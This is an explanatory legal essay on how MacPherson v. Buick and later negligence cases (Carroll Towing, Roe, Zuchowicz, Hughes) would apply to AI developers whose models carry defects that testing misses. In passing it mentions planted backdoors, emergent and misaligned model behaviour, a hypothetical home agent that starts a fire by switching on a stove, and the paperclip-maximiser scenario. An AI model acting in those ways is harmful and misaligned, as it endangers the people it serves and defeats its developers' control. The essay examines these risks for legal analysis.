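# MacPherson v. Buick and Liability for AI Defects That No Reasonable Inspection Would Reveal

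## What did MacPherson v. Buick decide about inspection?

The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, decided *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* in 1916. Law schools still teach the case as the start of modern product liability, the law on who pays when a product injures someone. The case was about a car with a wheel made of bad wood. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the carmaker owed a duty of care to the driver, who had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with the maker. That duty included inspection, and there was evidence that an inspection could have found the fault. If courts apply the same rule to makers of AI models, they will apply it to products whose faults can be much harder to find than bad wood.

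A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, trained on very large amounts of data, on which other firms build applications. Its developer runs text, code and images through a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, and changes the numbers until the network predicts the data well. The developer then trains the network to follow instructions, using examples of good answers and graded attempts at tasks. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line or can yet work out all of it from the numbers, the developer learns what the model does largely by trying it. Pre-release evaluation means testing the model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The developer then releases the model, either as an online service or by publishing the numbers for anyone to run. A deployer builds it into a product or service, which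 the public uses in ways no tester tried.

Some faults could get through all of this. An attacker may have planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input. Training may have produced emergent behaviour, which the developer neither designed nor intended. Or the model may have a dangerous ability that nobody noticed until a user exploited it. A defect that does not show in ordinary use is a latent defect, whether or not an inspection could find it. The harder case is an undiscoverable defect, which is a latent defect that no reasonable inspection available at release would have revealed.

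Donald MacPherson sued Buick in negligence, the branch of law that makes people pay for harm caused by their carelessness. A negligence plaintiff must prove four things: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, the breach caused the harm, and the plaintiff suffered damage (an actual injury or loss). Causation ordinarily means that the harm would not have happened without the breach (but-for causation). Cardozo's opinion is almost entirely about duty. What an inspection would have found matters mainly to breach and causation, about which he wrote very little.

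### The rule before 1916

Duty was the obstacle because of a doctrine called privity of contract. Two parties are in privity when they have a contract with each other, and under the old rule a manufacturer who made something carelessly was liable only to the person who had bought it from him. The leading case was *Winterbottom v. Wright*, decided in England in 1842. A contractor had promised the Postmaster General to keep a mail coach in repair, the coach broke down, and the injured driver sued the contractor. The driver lost because the contractor had made the promise only to the Postmaster General. Lord Abinger feared that if the driver could sue, every passenger and passer-by could too, with consequences "to which I can see no limit".

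New York made an exception ten years later. In *Thomas v. Winchester*, a medicine dealer had labelled belladonna, a poison, as extract of dandelion. A druggist bought it and used it in a prescription, and the patient recovered damages from the dealer although they had never dealt with each other. The court reasoned that the mistake had put life in imminent danger, which created a duty to strangers. But the judge who wrote the opinion added that a careless wagon builder would still owe nothing to a stranger who hired the wagon and was hurt when it overturned. Over the next six decades, the New York courts extended the exception to products less obviously dangerous than poison, including a painters' scaffold, bottles of aerated water and a restaurant coffee urn that exploded.

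Historians disagree about how firm the privity rule was. *A Revisionist History of Products Liability* argues that manufacturers of mass-market goods generally owed a duty in tort (the law of civil wrongs outside contract) well before Cardozo wrote. Still, carmakers could rely on privity in court as late as 1915. That year, a federal appeals court rejected a very similar claim over a defective wheel in *Cadillac Motor Car Co. v. Johnson*, even though Cadillac had boasted in its prospectus that every part it made passed "the scrutiny of trained inspectors".

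### The wheel

MacPherson was a stone cutter who made gravestones. He bought his Buick runabout from Close Brothers, a dealer in Schenectady, on 17 May 1910, according to *Unmanageable Risks* by the historian Sally Clarke (2005). Justice Betts described the accident in 1912, writing for the Appellate Division, New York's intermediate appeal court. On 25 July 1911 MacPherson was driving a sick man to hospital in Saratoga Springs. The car skidded a little, he corrected it, and as he steered back to the right he heard a smash and saw the left rear corner going down. The car hit a telephone pole and swung round, and MacPherson ended up under the rear axle. All twelve spokes of the left rear wheel had broken.

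The parties disputed even the car's speed. Betts put it at about fifteen miles an hour, based on evidence from the first trial. By the second trial, MacPherson's figure was eight. Buick said thirty, and argued that loose gravel had sent the car off the road and that the pole had broken the wheel. If so, the quality of the wood was irrelevant, but the jury believed MacPherson.

Buick bought the wheel from the Imperial Wheel Company of Flint, Michigan, a reputable firm whose factory stood about a hundred yards from Buick's own. Justice Kellogg described Buick's inspection in his opinion for the Appellate Division after the second trial. The wheel arrived with its ironwork on and one coat of primer, which covered the grain of the wood. Buick checked that the wheel ran true and that shipping had not marred it. Testers then drove the finished car roughly for several miles, taking sharp curves.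 Buick employed no wood expert, and nobody there examined the wood.

Buick road-tested the car for a few miles but did not check the wheel for the particular defect that could make it dangerous. Such a test can show that a wheel holds up on the day, and this wheel held up for more than a year afterward.

### Cardozo's test

The judge at the first trial stopped the case before it reached a jury. The Appellate Division ordered a second trial, which MacPherson won, and Buick appealed up to the Court of Appeals. Three judges joined Cardozo's opinion and a fourth agreed with the result. Chief Judge Willard Bartlett was the only dissenter.

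Cardozo first held that a manufacturer owes a duty to strangers if the product is "reasonably certain to place life and limb in peril when negligently made". The danger must be "not merely possible, but probable", because almost anything can hurt someone if it is defective. Buick had designed this car to go fifty miles an hour, and injury was almost certain unless its wheels were sound. The question at this step is how likely injury is if the manufacturer has been careless, regardless of how often manufacturers are careless.

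The maker must also know that people other than the buyer will use the product, and will use it "without new tests". Buick knew that others would use the car, because it had three seats and the buyer was a dealer, who could be expected not to drive it. The words about tests go back to an older New York case in which a steam boiler had exploded. The buyer had tested the boiler himself, so the manufacturer knew that its own test was not the last, and the court held it not liable to the people the explosion hurt. No one between Buick and MacPherson was going to test the car, so the wood would go uninspected unless Buick inspected it.

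Where both conditions hold, the manufacturer has a duty to make the thing carefully, regardless of contract. Cardozo allowed that a relation might still be too remote to create a duty, and he left open whether a component maker such as Imperial would owe one.

Cardozo turned to inspection only near the end of the opinion, where he rejected Buick's argument that it could trust a reputable supplier. He reasoned that an employer who buys a tool for a workman may rely on the toolmaker, since making tools is not the employer's business. But Buick's business was making cars, so it was responsible for the finished product and could not sell it without putting the components through "ordinary and simple tests." He added that the obligation to inspect varies with the nature of the thing, and "the more probable the danger, the greater the need of caution."

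Cardozo used the phrase "ordinary and simple tests" to describe what the trial judge had required of Buick, not to limit what courts could require. Buick had not met even that requirement. Cardozo did not have to decide whether a more dangerous product would call for difficult and expensive tests, though his sliding scale suggests that it might.

### Did anyone concede that inspection would have found the defect?

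Cardozo wrote only that "there is evidence" that reasonable inspection could have discovered the defect and that Buick omitted the inspection. A court reviewing a jury's verdict ordinarily asks whether the evidence was enough to support it, rather than deciding the facts itself. Retellings of the case often go further and treat the point as settled, and some say Buick conceded it. *Donald C. MacPherson, Respondent, v. Buick Motor Company, Appellant*, an entry in H2O's online casebook, states as fact that reasonable inspection could have discovered the defect.

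The word "conceded" does appear in the official report of *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (New York Court of Appeals, 1916), which summarises the lawyers' arguments before the opinion. MacPherson's lawyer used it about the car's speed, saying that Buick had put the car out, "as here conceded", to run at fifty miles an hour. The summary of Buick's argument deals only with duty. Its lawyer contended that a car is not inherently dangerous and that Buick therefore owed no duty to a stranger. By that stage the parties were no longer arguing about whether the defect was discoverable, which may be how the idea of a concession spread.

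Buick fought hard on the facts at trial. It sent a lawyer from Detroit and called as experts the director of a testing laboratory at Purdue University and leading car and wheel makers from around the country. Jeffrey Van Detta's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) quotes this account from Cardozo's biographer Andrew Kaufman.

The jury decided the case on the theory, described in Bartlett's dissent, that if a weak wheel made the car inherently dangerous, the law would treat Buick as knowing of the defect "so far as it might be discovered" by reasonable inspection and reasonable tests. Kellogg reported the jury instruction in much the same terms. Under this theory, a maker is treated as knowing what a careful maker would have known, which excludes defects that reasonable inspection would have missed. Kellogg kept that limit in his own holding, which made Buick responsible for any defect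 that reasonable inspection and testing "would have discovered". This is in effect the but-for requirement applied to inspection.

Neither court had to decide where the limit lay. Kellogg wrote that because Buick had shown no real care over the safety of the wheel, how much care would have excused it was "not material".

Bartlett noted that Imperial had supplied Buick with 80,000 wheels and that none had proved to contain defective wood before this accident. This seems to hurt MacPherson's case, though it bears less on whether Buick owed a duty than on how much inspection the duty required, since a careful firm spends less on looking for faults that never turn up. Kellogg had already addressed a similar argument. Other carmakers inspected their wheels no better than Buick did and had no accidents, but he thought this proved only that the manufacturer "had been very lucky". He accepted that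 a clean record and the habits of the trade are relevant evidence when nobody would expect the danger, but he did not think they were an excuse when any ordinary person knows what a weak wheel will do.

Kellogg's argument seems stronger. Buick never examined the wood, so the figure shows only that 80,000 wheels had not yet been found to fail because of bad wood, not that they were sound. There were also some warning signs in the trade. Clarke cites a March 1909 item in the journal *Horseless Age* headed "Increase in Number of Front Wheel Failures". Bartlett himself did not rely much on the number. He dissented because he thought the precedents on privity barred the claim. He wrote that a bad wheel at eight miles an hour was no more dangerous on a car than on a horse-drawn carriage, and he thought any needed change in the law should come from the legislature.

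### Would an inspection have found it?

The evidence suggests, but does not settle, that inspection would have revealed the defect. Betts noted testimony that nearly all the spokes were of inferior hickory, brittle or "brash" (apt to snap suddenly across the grain), and that practicable tests would have shown this before the wood went into the wheel. The timing matters because Buick received the wheel finished and painted.

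Clarke, who worked from the trial record, describes a clash between local carriage makers, who judged hickory by looking at it, and Buick's expert W. K. Hatt, a civil engineer who had supervised the Forest Service's tests of woods for vehicles. One carriage maker, Adelbert Payne, testified that he "never let a wheel come painted"; he had his wheels delivered oiled so that he could see the wood. In David Peck's earlier account of the trial, Hatt dismisses the carriage makers' methods and judges hickory by its growth rings, counting five to twenty-five to the inch as good. Clarke points out that Peck omitted Hatt's agreement with the carriage makers that weight was an important sign of strength. Buick's expert had therefore endorsed at least one cheap test that Buick had not used. Hatt also avoided the question of MacPherson's own wheel.

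Clarke also gives the best reason for doubt, quoting Arthur Koehler's 1933 bulletin for the US Department of Agriculture on the causes of brashness. Koehler found that fungal decay, one of those causes, can reduce wood's resistance to shock before an inspector could readily recognise any decay. If MacPherson's spokes had failed for that reason, an expert looking at the bare wood might have passed them. Nothing in the appeal opinions indicates that they failed that way. Testimony that almost every spoke was poor hickory suggests bad timber more than early rot, though a wheel can have both.

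The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn thought the bare facts favoured Buick, because the supplier's paint had kept Buick from seeing the bad wood and MacPherson had hauled heavy stones in the car for a year. Peter Strauss, a Columbia law professor, repeats this view in Columbia Magazine's *How a Broken Wheel Led to the Birth of Modern Product-Liability Law*. Llewellyn still approved of the decision as a response to mass production. The point about the stones is weaker than it sounds, since on Betts's account MacPherson did not use the car between the autumn of 1910 and May 1911, and the jury blamed the wheel alone.

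Kellogg directly answered the point about the paint in his opinion. Buick chose whether its wheels came primed, oiled or bare. It could have bought them bare and had an expert look at them, or scraped off some of the primer and weighed the wheel. Kellogg reasoned that there must be some way to judge the wood in a finished wheel, and that if there was none, "it must be negligence" to buy wheels in so finished a state. On that view, a maker cannot excuse a failure to inspect by pointing to an obstacle it chose. This argument was an aside, since Kellogg believed that tests existed, and Cardozo did not repeat it.

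MacPherson therefore won on evidence that the defect was discoverable. The jury had instructions to hold Buick to what reasonable inspection could discover, and Buick had not examined the wood at all. Had the jury found the defect undiscoverable, those instructions would have favored a verdict for Buick. But no such finding came up on appeal, and Cardozo laid down no rule for it. His opinion also does not support strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. He described a manufacturer who is liable "if he is negligent", and the tort scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, in *The Myths of MacPherson*, count it as a myth that he was adopting an early form of strict liability.

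In a photo caption in her later book *Trust and Power*, Clarke writes that Cardozo had told carmakers their best defence was evidence of tests and inspections. Ford was already using that defence in 1916, when it answered a lawsuit over a wheel by stressing the nine tests it relied on. Buick had run no tests on the wood, so its case could not raise the question of whether a manufacturer is liable for a defect it missed after running every sensible test.

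## What happens in negligence law when inspection would not have found the defect?

A manufacturer that ran every sensible test and still missed the defect should ordinarily win a negligence case about failure to inspect. The plaintiff must identify a test that the manufacturer left out. To establish breach, the plaintiff must prove that reasonable care required the test, and to establish but-for causation, that the test would more likely than not have caught the defect in time to prevent the harm. MacPherson's jury could readily find both, since on his evidence a look at the bare wood would have shown poor hickory. When a test is worth running but often misses the defect, a plaintiff may be able to prove breach but not causation.

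### How much testing does care require?

Cardozo supported his view that Buick should have tested its wheels with a case that also helps defendants, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Richmond and Danville Railroad Company v. Elliott* (1893). A switchman lost his leg when a locomotive boiler exploded in an Atlanta rail yard. The explosion exposed a flaw in an iron casting. The railroad had bought the engine, and argued that reasonable care could not have revealed the flaw. The Court thought that the buyer of a machine does not necessarily have to "tear it to pieces" to look for hidden defects, and may assume that a manufacturer of recognised standing has tested the parts. The buyer may still have to run the ordinary tests of strength and efficiency before using the machine. But if the railroad had run all of those tests and they "had disclosed no defect", a court could not hold it negligent merely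 because a latent defect existed.

This was guidance for a new trial. The Court had already decided to reverse the switchman's $10,000 verdict because the jury had heard speculative evidence about his chances of promotion. The passage also concerns a buyer, whereas a maker can get at the parts before assembly and so may have to run tests that no buyer would. Still, Cardozo's opinion does not reject the part of the passage that protects a company once it has done the testing.

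"Ordinary" tests are a poor standard if the whole trade tests badly, as Kellogg thought carmakers did. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) gave a more general way to decide how much precaution is enough. In January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near the barge's bottom, and it sank because nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, who was supposed to look after it, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier and later made up an excuse for his absence. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended.

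He wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

Cardozo had already said that a more probable danger calls for more caution. Hand's formula also accounts for the severity of the harm and the burden of preventing it. Hand put no figures into the formula and held only that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away.

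Made-up figures show how the formula would apply to testing an AI model. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of failing in a way that causes $500 million of harm, which is an expected loss of $5 million. If a $1 million test would catch 40% of such failures in time, it would save $2 million on average, so leaving it out is a breach. If the test would catch only 5%, it would save $250,000, and the developer may leave it out. The break-even catch rate is 20%. The cost of the test should be compared with the loss that the test itself would prevent. Comparing it with the whole $5 million would wrongly require even the 5% test, which would leave most of the risk in place.

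By the same arithmetic, a careful developer can end up releasing a defective model. After the 40% test, $3 million of expected loss remains. Suppose a second $1 million test would catch 40% of what the first one missed. It would save $1.2 million, so reasonable care requires it too. A third test, just as good, would save only $720,000, which is less than it costs, so the developer can stop. It then releases the model with a 0.36% chance of the $500 million disaster, and if the disaster happens, the victims cannot recover for a failure to inspect. A real developer might be entitled to stop sooner. A defect that slips past one test often slips past similar ones, so each extra test tends to be worth less than the example assumes.

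### The ampoules and the steel drift

A developer can weigh only the risks that it knows about or ought to know about. On 13 October 1947 two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, and the spinal anaesthetic left both paralysed from the waist down. The anaesthetic came in sealed glass ampoules, which the hospital stored in phenol, a disinfectant, to keep the outsides sterile. Phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see or feel. In *Roe v Minister of Health*, the English Court of Appeal (Somervell, Denning and Morris, 1954) held that neither the anaesthetist nor the hospital was liable in negligence.

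Causation was fairly easy in this case, and breach was the obstacle. The lawyer for the anaesthetist, Dr Graham, conceded that a strong dye in the phenol would probably have exposed the leak. Some other hospitals already used one, and the burden was close to nothing. Lord Justice Somervell said it would have taken "the speaking of a sentence" to a nurse. But Graham did not know that glass could crack invisibly, and a competent anaesthetist in 1947 would not have known it either. British doctors first read of the risk in a 1951 textbook. Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." In Hand's terms, P is the probability as a careful person would have judged it at the time, and Graham had no reason to think any danger remained after he had looked over each ampoule.

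Denning added that a hospital that continued the practice after the textbook's warning could not complain if a court found it negligent. He believed this accident had first revealed the danger. So the first people hurt by an undiscoverable defect may get nothing, while later victims have a good claim. Denning accepted this as a necessary consequence of medical progress. He feared that if hospitals had to pay for everything that went wrong, doctors would think more of their own safety than of their patients.

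*Roe* may protect AI developers less than it first appears to. Graham checked for cracks because he knew that phenol in the spine would be a "terribly serious danger", but he did not know that his check could miss a crack. A developer that knows its evaluations miss some dangerous behaviour cannot plead the same ignorance, though it may still be able to argue that no better test existed.

Whether a defect is discoverable also depends on who is inspecting. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills Ltd* (1959), a maintenance fitter was hammering a drift, a metal bar, to knock out a metal key when a chip flew off the drift into his eye. The drift looked sound, but its manufacturer had heat-treated it badly and left it much too hard. Only tests that nobody would expect an employer to run could have revealed this. The employer had bought the drift from a reputable supplier, who had bought it from a reputable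 maker, and the House of Lords held that the employer was not liable. Viscount Simonds thought that otherwise every employer who provided tools would be acting "at his peril", however careful he was.

The fitter already had a judgment against the manufacturer, whose carelessness lay in how it had made the drift. A plaintiff who can prove that kind of fault does not need to show that an inspection of the finished product would have found anything. The same should be true of AI. If a developer trains a model on data that it had good reason to distrust, and the data causes the defect, the plaintiff can rely on the careless training even if no later test would have caught the result. (The plaintiff would then have to prove that careful training would have avoided the defect, which may be no easier.)

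In *Employer's Liability for Defective Equipment*, a student note in the *Sydney Law Review*, Anderson complained that the Lords had not drawn a sensible distinction. They accepted that an employer could be liable for the carelessness of a contractor who carried out the employer's own duty, but not for the carelessness of a manufacturer who sold the employer a tool. Anderson suggested that, on this reasoning, an employer who bought a drift from stock would not be liable, while one who had the manufacturer make it to special order might be.

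Ten years later, the UK Parliament passed the *Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969*. If an employee is injured by a defect in work equipment that is wholly or partly a third party's fault, the Act treats the injury as also due to the employer's negligence, even if nobody can identify the third party. It would have given the fitter his claim against the mill. But the Act still requires someone to have been at fault, so it does not help a worker injured by a defect that nobody was careless about.

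### Would the test have caught it?

If the developer in the example skipped the 40% test and the disaster happened, the developer is in breach. But the test would have missed six in ten such disasters, so the victims would more likely than not have suffered the same harm anyway. Under the ordinary rule, they recover nothing. Neither does any other plaintiff in the same position, even though the test would have prevented four in ten of these disasters. The developer has saved $1 million and expects to pay no damages for skipping the test.

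In the example, this happens with any $1 million test that catches between 20% and 50% of failures. The range is wider for more dangerous models. If the possible harm were $5 billion, the expected loss would be $50 million, and a careful developer would have to run the test if it caught more than 2% of failures. The plaintiff would still have to show a catch rate above 50%. Greater possible harm therefore increases the number of tests a careful developer must run, but does not make a developer liable for skipping tests that usually miss the failure.

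A developer that skips more tests can be more exposed to liability. If it skipped both of the tests that care required in the example, they would together have caught 64% of failures, which is enough for the plaintiff to prove causation. If it skipped only one, that test would have caught 40%, which is not enough. Plaintiffs will therefore usually do better to challenge the testing programme as a whole than a single missing test.

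Hand faced a similar causation problem in *Carroll Towing*, where the missing precaution was a bargee on board, who would in effect have been an inspector. Hand divided the damage to the barge into two parts. The bargee's absence did not cause the barge to break loose and hit the tanker, because the men handling the lines would not have listened to him. The owner could recover that part of its loss in full. After the collision, though, the bargee would have gone below, found the hole and called for help, and two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

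A plaintiff suing an AI developer would need to show both that testing would have revealed the defect and that the developer would then have fixed it, added safeguards or held the model back. If there was a 60% chance that the test would catch the defect and an 80% chance that the developer would have responded effectively, the combined chance is only 48%, so the claim fails. Developers probably won't argue very hard that they would have released the model anyway, however, because that means admitting they would have knowingly sold something dangerous, which sounds worse than skipping a test.

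Missed diagnoses raise a very similar problem. Kenneth Simons's *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome* gives the example of a late cancer diagnosis that increases a patient's risk of death from 30% to 45%. If the patient dies, there may be no feasible way to tell whether earlier diagnosis would have saved them. Only one in three of the patients who die would have lived with a prompt diagnosis, so under the ordinary rule every family loses.

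Some American courts deal with this by letting the patient recover for the lost chance itself, usually with damages in proportion to that chance. In the AI example, the developer would then owe 40% of $500 million, or $200 million. A 1% chance of owing that much comes to $2 million, which is what the test was worth, so the developer would save money by running it. But courts have mostly limited this rule to medical cases, and a plaintiff suing over an AI model could not count on it.

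### Weil's objection and Ramakrishnan's reply

Nobody is likely to know the catch rate in a real case. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this kind of uncertainty will often defeat negligence claims against AI developers. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), explains the argument with the example of a model whose bad advice physically injures someone. Even if the plaintiff proves that the developer should have done more safety testing before release, she must still prove that more testing would have prevented her injury. That may be difficult, because AI models are so opaque that nobody can trace the chain of causes through them. Weil concludes that developers should face strict liability. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of his position, lists the need to prove negligence as one of the two main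 shortcomings of current law, along with its limits on punitive damages.

The objection is serious, but opacity may be less of a barrier than it sounds. The plaintiff has to show only what the missing test would have revealed, not how the model produced the advice. A broken wheel is hard to test again, but if the developer has kept the released version of a model, experts can run the missing test on it after the accident and see whether the behaviour appears. The developer would object, often fairly, that people who already know what to look for find more than people who don't. That objection would be strongest where the missing test was an open-ended search by human testers, and much weaker where it was a fixed set of questions.

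Ramakrishnan replies to Weil mainly from precedent. Courts have often relaxed the proof of causation when the ordinary standard would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for instance, the injured person can rarely prove that they would have read and obeyed a warning. Many courts apply a "heeding presumption", which lets the case go to the jury on fairly weak evidence that they would have. This seems most useful for deciding how the developer would have responded to an alarming test result. A court could presume that the developer would have heeded the result, just as it presumes that a customer would have heeded a label. The presumption is less helpful for deciding whether the test would have produced an alarming result.

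Ramakrishnan's best-known authority for that is a federal appeal about an overdose. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, Judge Guido Calabresi (1998) considered the case of a woman whose doctors had prescribed twice the maximum authorised dose of the drug Danocrine. She took that dose for a month and then the maximum dose for a little over two months. She later developed primary pulmonary hypertension, a rare and fatal lung disease, and died in 1991. The government, which was responsible for the doctors, admitted that the prescription was negligent. Her husband still had to prove that the excess had caused the disease, because the negligence made no difference if the permitted dose would have done the same. Hardly anyone had ever taken so much of the drug, and there were no formal studies of its effects at that dose.

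Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a court or jury may find that the negligence caused it. The negligent party must then produce evidence that it did not. He traced the idea partly to Cardozo, who had applied it in *Martin v. Herzog* (1920) to a vehicle travelling at night without lights. The law required lights in order to prevent collisions, so a collision in the dark was enough to establish causation unless the party without lights could show, for example, that there had been a full moon. As late as 1929, however, a New York court rejected a claim by the family of a man found unconscious at the bottom of a stairway that was unlit in breach of a statute, because nobody could prove that the darkness had made him fall.

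Calabresi records that the trial judge had awarded just over $1 million. The appeal court upheld the award. Calabresi's reasoning would apply in much the same way to a skipped safety test. Developers test models to reduce the chance of harmful behaviour. If a developer carelessly leaves out a test for one kind of behaviour, and the model then injures someone by behaving that way, the developer would have to show that the test would have made no difference.

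There are reasons not to put too much weight on the case. The court applied Connecticut law, which other states need not follow. Kenneth Abraham (2013), in *Self-Proving Causation*, calls the case the most "provocative" decision of its kind, and Ramakrishnan concedes that Calabresi's version of the rule may especially favor plaintiffs. The husband also had some direct evidence. A lung specialist who had treated his wife testified that the timing of her illness pointed to the overdose and not merely to the drug, and Calabresi noted that this testimony made the case stronger than the rule required.

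Ramakrishnan also mentions the suits over asbestos and DES, a pregnancy drug, but the best-known difficulty in those suits was identifying which company's product had done the damage. *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) is closer to the problem of a missing test. A father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and the California Supreme Court made the hotel prove that a lifeguard would not have saved them. The court reasoned in part that a lifeguard would also have been a witness, so the hotel's carelessness had deprived the family of evidence. A developer that skips a test similarly leaves no record of what the test would have found.

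The closest case is *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a ship's captain decided not to go back for a sailor who had fallen overboard. Nobody had seen the man for more than five hours before the crew noticed that he was missing, and a search might well have found nothing. The federal appeals court still made the shipowner pay full damages. If a court took the same view of a skipped AI test, a plaintiff might win even if the test had only a 40% chance of catching the defect. But a shipowner has a special duty to its crew at sea, and a court could easily confine the decision to rescues.

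Calabresi's rule would not clearly win the case for that plaintiff. It shifts the task of producing evidence to the developer, and a developer with solid figures showing that the test misses six defects in ten has evidence similar to Cardozo's full moon. The rule helps plaintiffs most when nobody knows how well the missing test works, and least when good evidence shows that it works badly. This should give developers a reason to measure how reliable their tests are. But Ramakrishnan warns that companies that expect lawsuits have a reason not to gather evidence about the harm their products can do.

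He also points out that juries usually return a single verdict on the whole claim, without separate findings on breach and causation, so strong proof of carelessness can make up for weaker proof that it caused the harm. This could happen in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California suit over a teenager's suicide. The family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model into one week so that it could release the model a day before a rival product from Google. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and that GPT-4o had passed. If a jury believed the family's allegation, it might need little persuading that the full evaluation would have found a problem, even though nobody can say exactly what.

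All of these relaxations require the plaintiff to establish a breach first. The government had admitted negligence in *Zuchowicz*, the hotel in *Haft* had broken a statute, and the captain in *Gardner* should have searched. If the developer ran every test that care required, its testing involved no careless omission to which a court could apply a presumption. The plaintiff would have to find carelessness elsewhere, perhaps in how the developer trained the model or in the decision to release it at all.

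## How precisely must an AI developer have been able to foresee the harm?

A developer can expect a kind of harm without being able to find the defect that will cause it. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) imagines an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little or no supervision) running the appliances in someone's home. While the owner sleeps, it turns on the stove and starts a fire. Any developer could foresee that the agent would sometimes switch on the wrong appliance, and that a stove left on at night can burn people. But suppose the agent turned on the stove because the owner's calendar mentioned a birthday cake. Reasonable testing might not have revealed that defect. The injured owner will argue that the developer foresaw the risk of fire, and the developer will respond that nobody could have foreseen that a calendar entry would lead to one.

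Both descriptions are accurate, and the outcome may depend on which one the court uses. The broader one helps the owner a lot because some precautions work even if nobody finds the fault. For example, the developer could have made the agent ask before turning on anything hot. If reasonable care required that precaution, the owner does not have to prove that a test would have exposed the problem with the calendar, and a developer that ran every sensible test could still lose.

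### Duty, breach and proximate cause

Foreseeability matters at three stages of a negligence case. When deciding duty, a judge may ask whether the defendant should have expected to endanger people like the plaintiff. When deciding breach, a jury asks how likely and how serious the harm would have looked to a reasonable person beforehand, which are P and L in Hand's formula. The last stage is proximate cause. The defendant is not liable if the harm was too far removed from the risks that made the conduct careless, even if it would not have happened without the breach.

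Judges have long disagreed about whether foreseeability should be considered mainly under duty or under proximate cause. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), a railroad guard helping a passenger aboard a train dislodged a package, which turned out to hold fireworks. The explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Cardozo held that the railroad owed her no duty, because nobody could have expected the guard's act to endanger her. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes everyone else a duty of care, and that foreseeability belongs under proximate cause.

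The disagreement affects who decides the case. Duty is a question for the judge, who can dismiss the claim before trial, whereas breach and proximate cause usually go to the jury. Abungu relies on a survey by law professor Jonathan Cardi, who found in 2011 that nearly all American courts considered foreseeability when deciding duty. Most considered the particular injury or risk, and only a handful consistently considered a general category. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from duty altogether. Kentucky did something similar in 2013, largely because its judges had been dismissing too many claims. Abungu puts New York, where MacPherson sued, among the states that look closely at the facts.

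Courts require less detail about the foreseeable harm at the breach stage. Cardi gives the example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They were equally careless, because they ran the same risks. At the proximate cause stage, courts commonly ask whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". The court must still decide how general that description should be.

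### A known danger by an unexpected route

The House of Lords faced this problem in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), which Abungu cites as an example of British courts' generosity to people with physical injuries. Post Office workers had left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, and a lamp fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, badly burning the younger boy, who was eight. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. The Lords allowed it because the workers should have foreseen that a child might be burned by a lamp, and the explosion was only an unexpected way for that to happen.

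A year later, the English Court of Appeal took a narrower view of foreseeable harm in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*. An asbestos-cement lid slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid at a factory. Nobody was splashed, but a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a worker, because the heat had set off a chemical change in the lid that nobody in the industry knew about. The court held that the employer was not liable, since an eruption was a different kind of accident from the foreseeable splash.

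The two decisions are hard to reconcile, because a court could have said in both cases that the defendant should have foreseen burns. One possible distinction is that everyone knows a lamp can set things on fire, while nobody knew that the lid could make the liquid erupt. On that view, the owner's kitchen fire resembles *Hughes*, because the developer knew that its agent could turn on a stove and that stoves burn people. *Doughty* would help a developer whose model hurt someone through a property that nobody knew such models had.

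In *Hughes*, the unexpected route was irrelevant only because the workers had been careless about burns when they left the lamps and the open hole where children could reach them. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would likewise need to show that the developer had been careless about the kind of harm that occurred.

### How broadly should courts describe the risks of AI?

Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability. If courts keep to negligence instead, Abungu writes, Weil wants them to take a "capacious" view of foreseeability when deciding proximate cause. A developer that should have anticipated the general risk would then be liable even if nobody could have predicted the specific harm.

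In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) reaches much the same conclusion by dividing AI failures into types. When a model malfunctions, she thinks, the damage is usually what anyone would expect from a malfunction. Misalignment, where a model pursues different goals from the ones people gave it, is harder because experts constantly warn about it but can rarely say what form it will take. Lior would describe the risk broadly because AI companies know the problem is inherent in the technology and sell the technology anyway. If courts insisted on detail, she argues, companies could use misalignment to escape liability altogether.

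Lior's argument is convincing where developers have seen their own models misbehave in similar ways. It is weaker where she infers that developers can foresee catastrophe from a well-known thought experiment, in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible uses up the Earth to do it. If a thought experiment were enough, almost any harm would count as foreseeable. Test results from the developer's own models, or accidents involving similar models, would be much better evidence.

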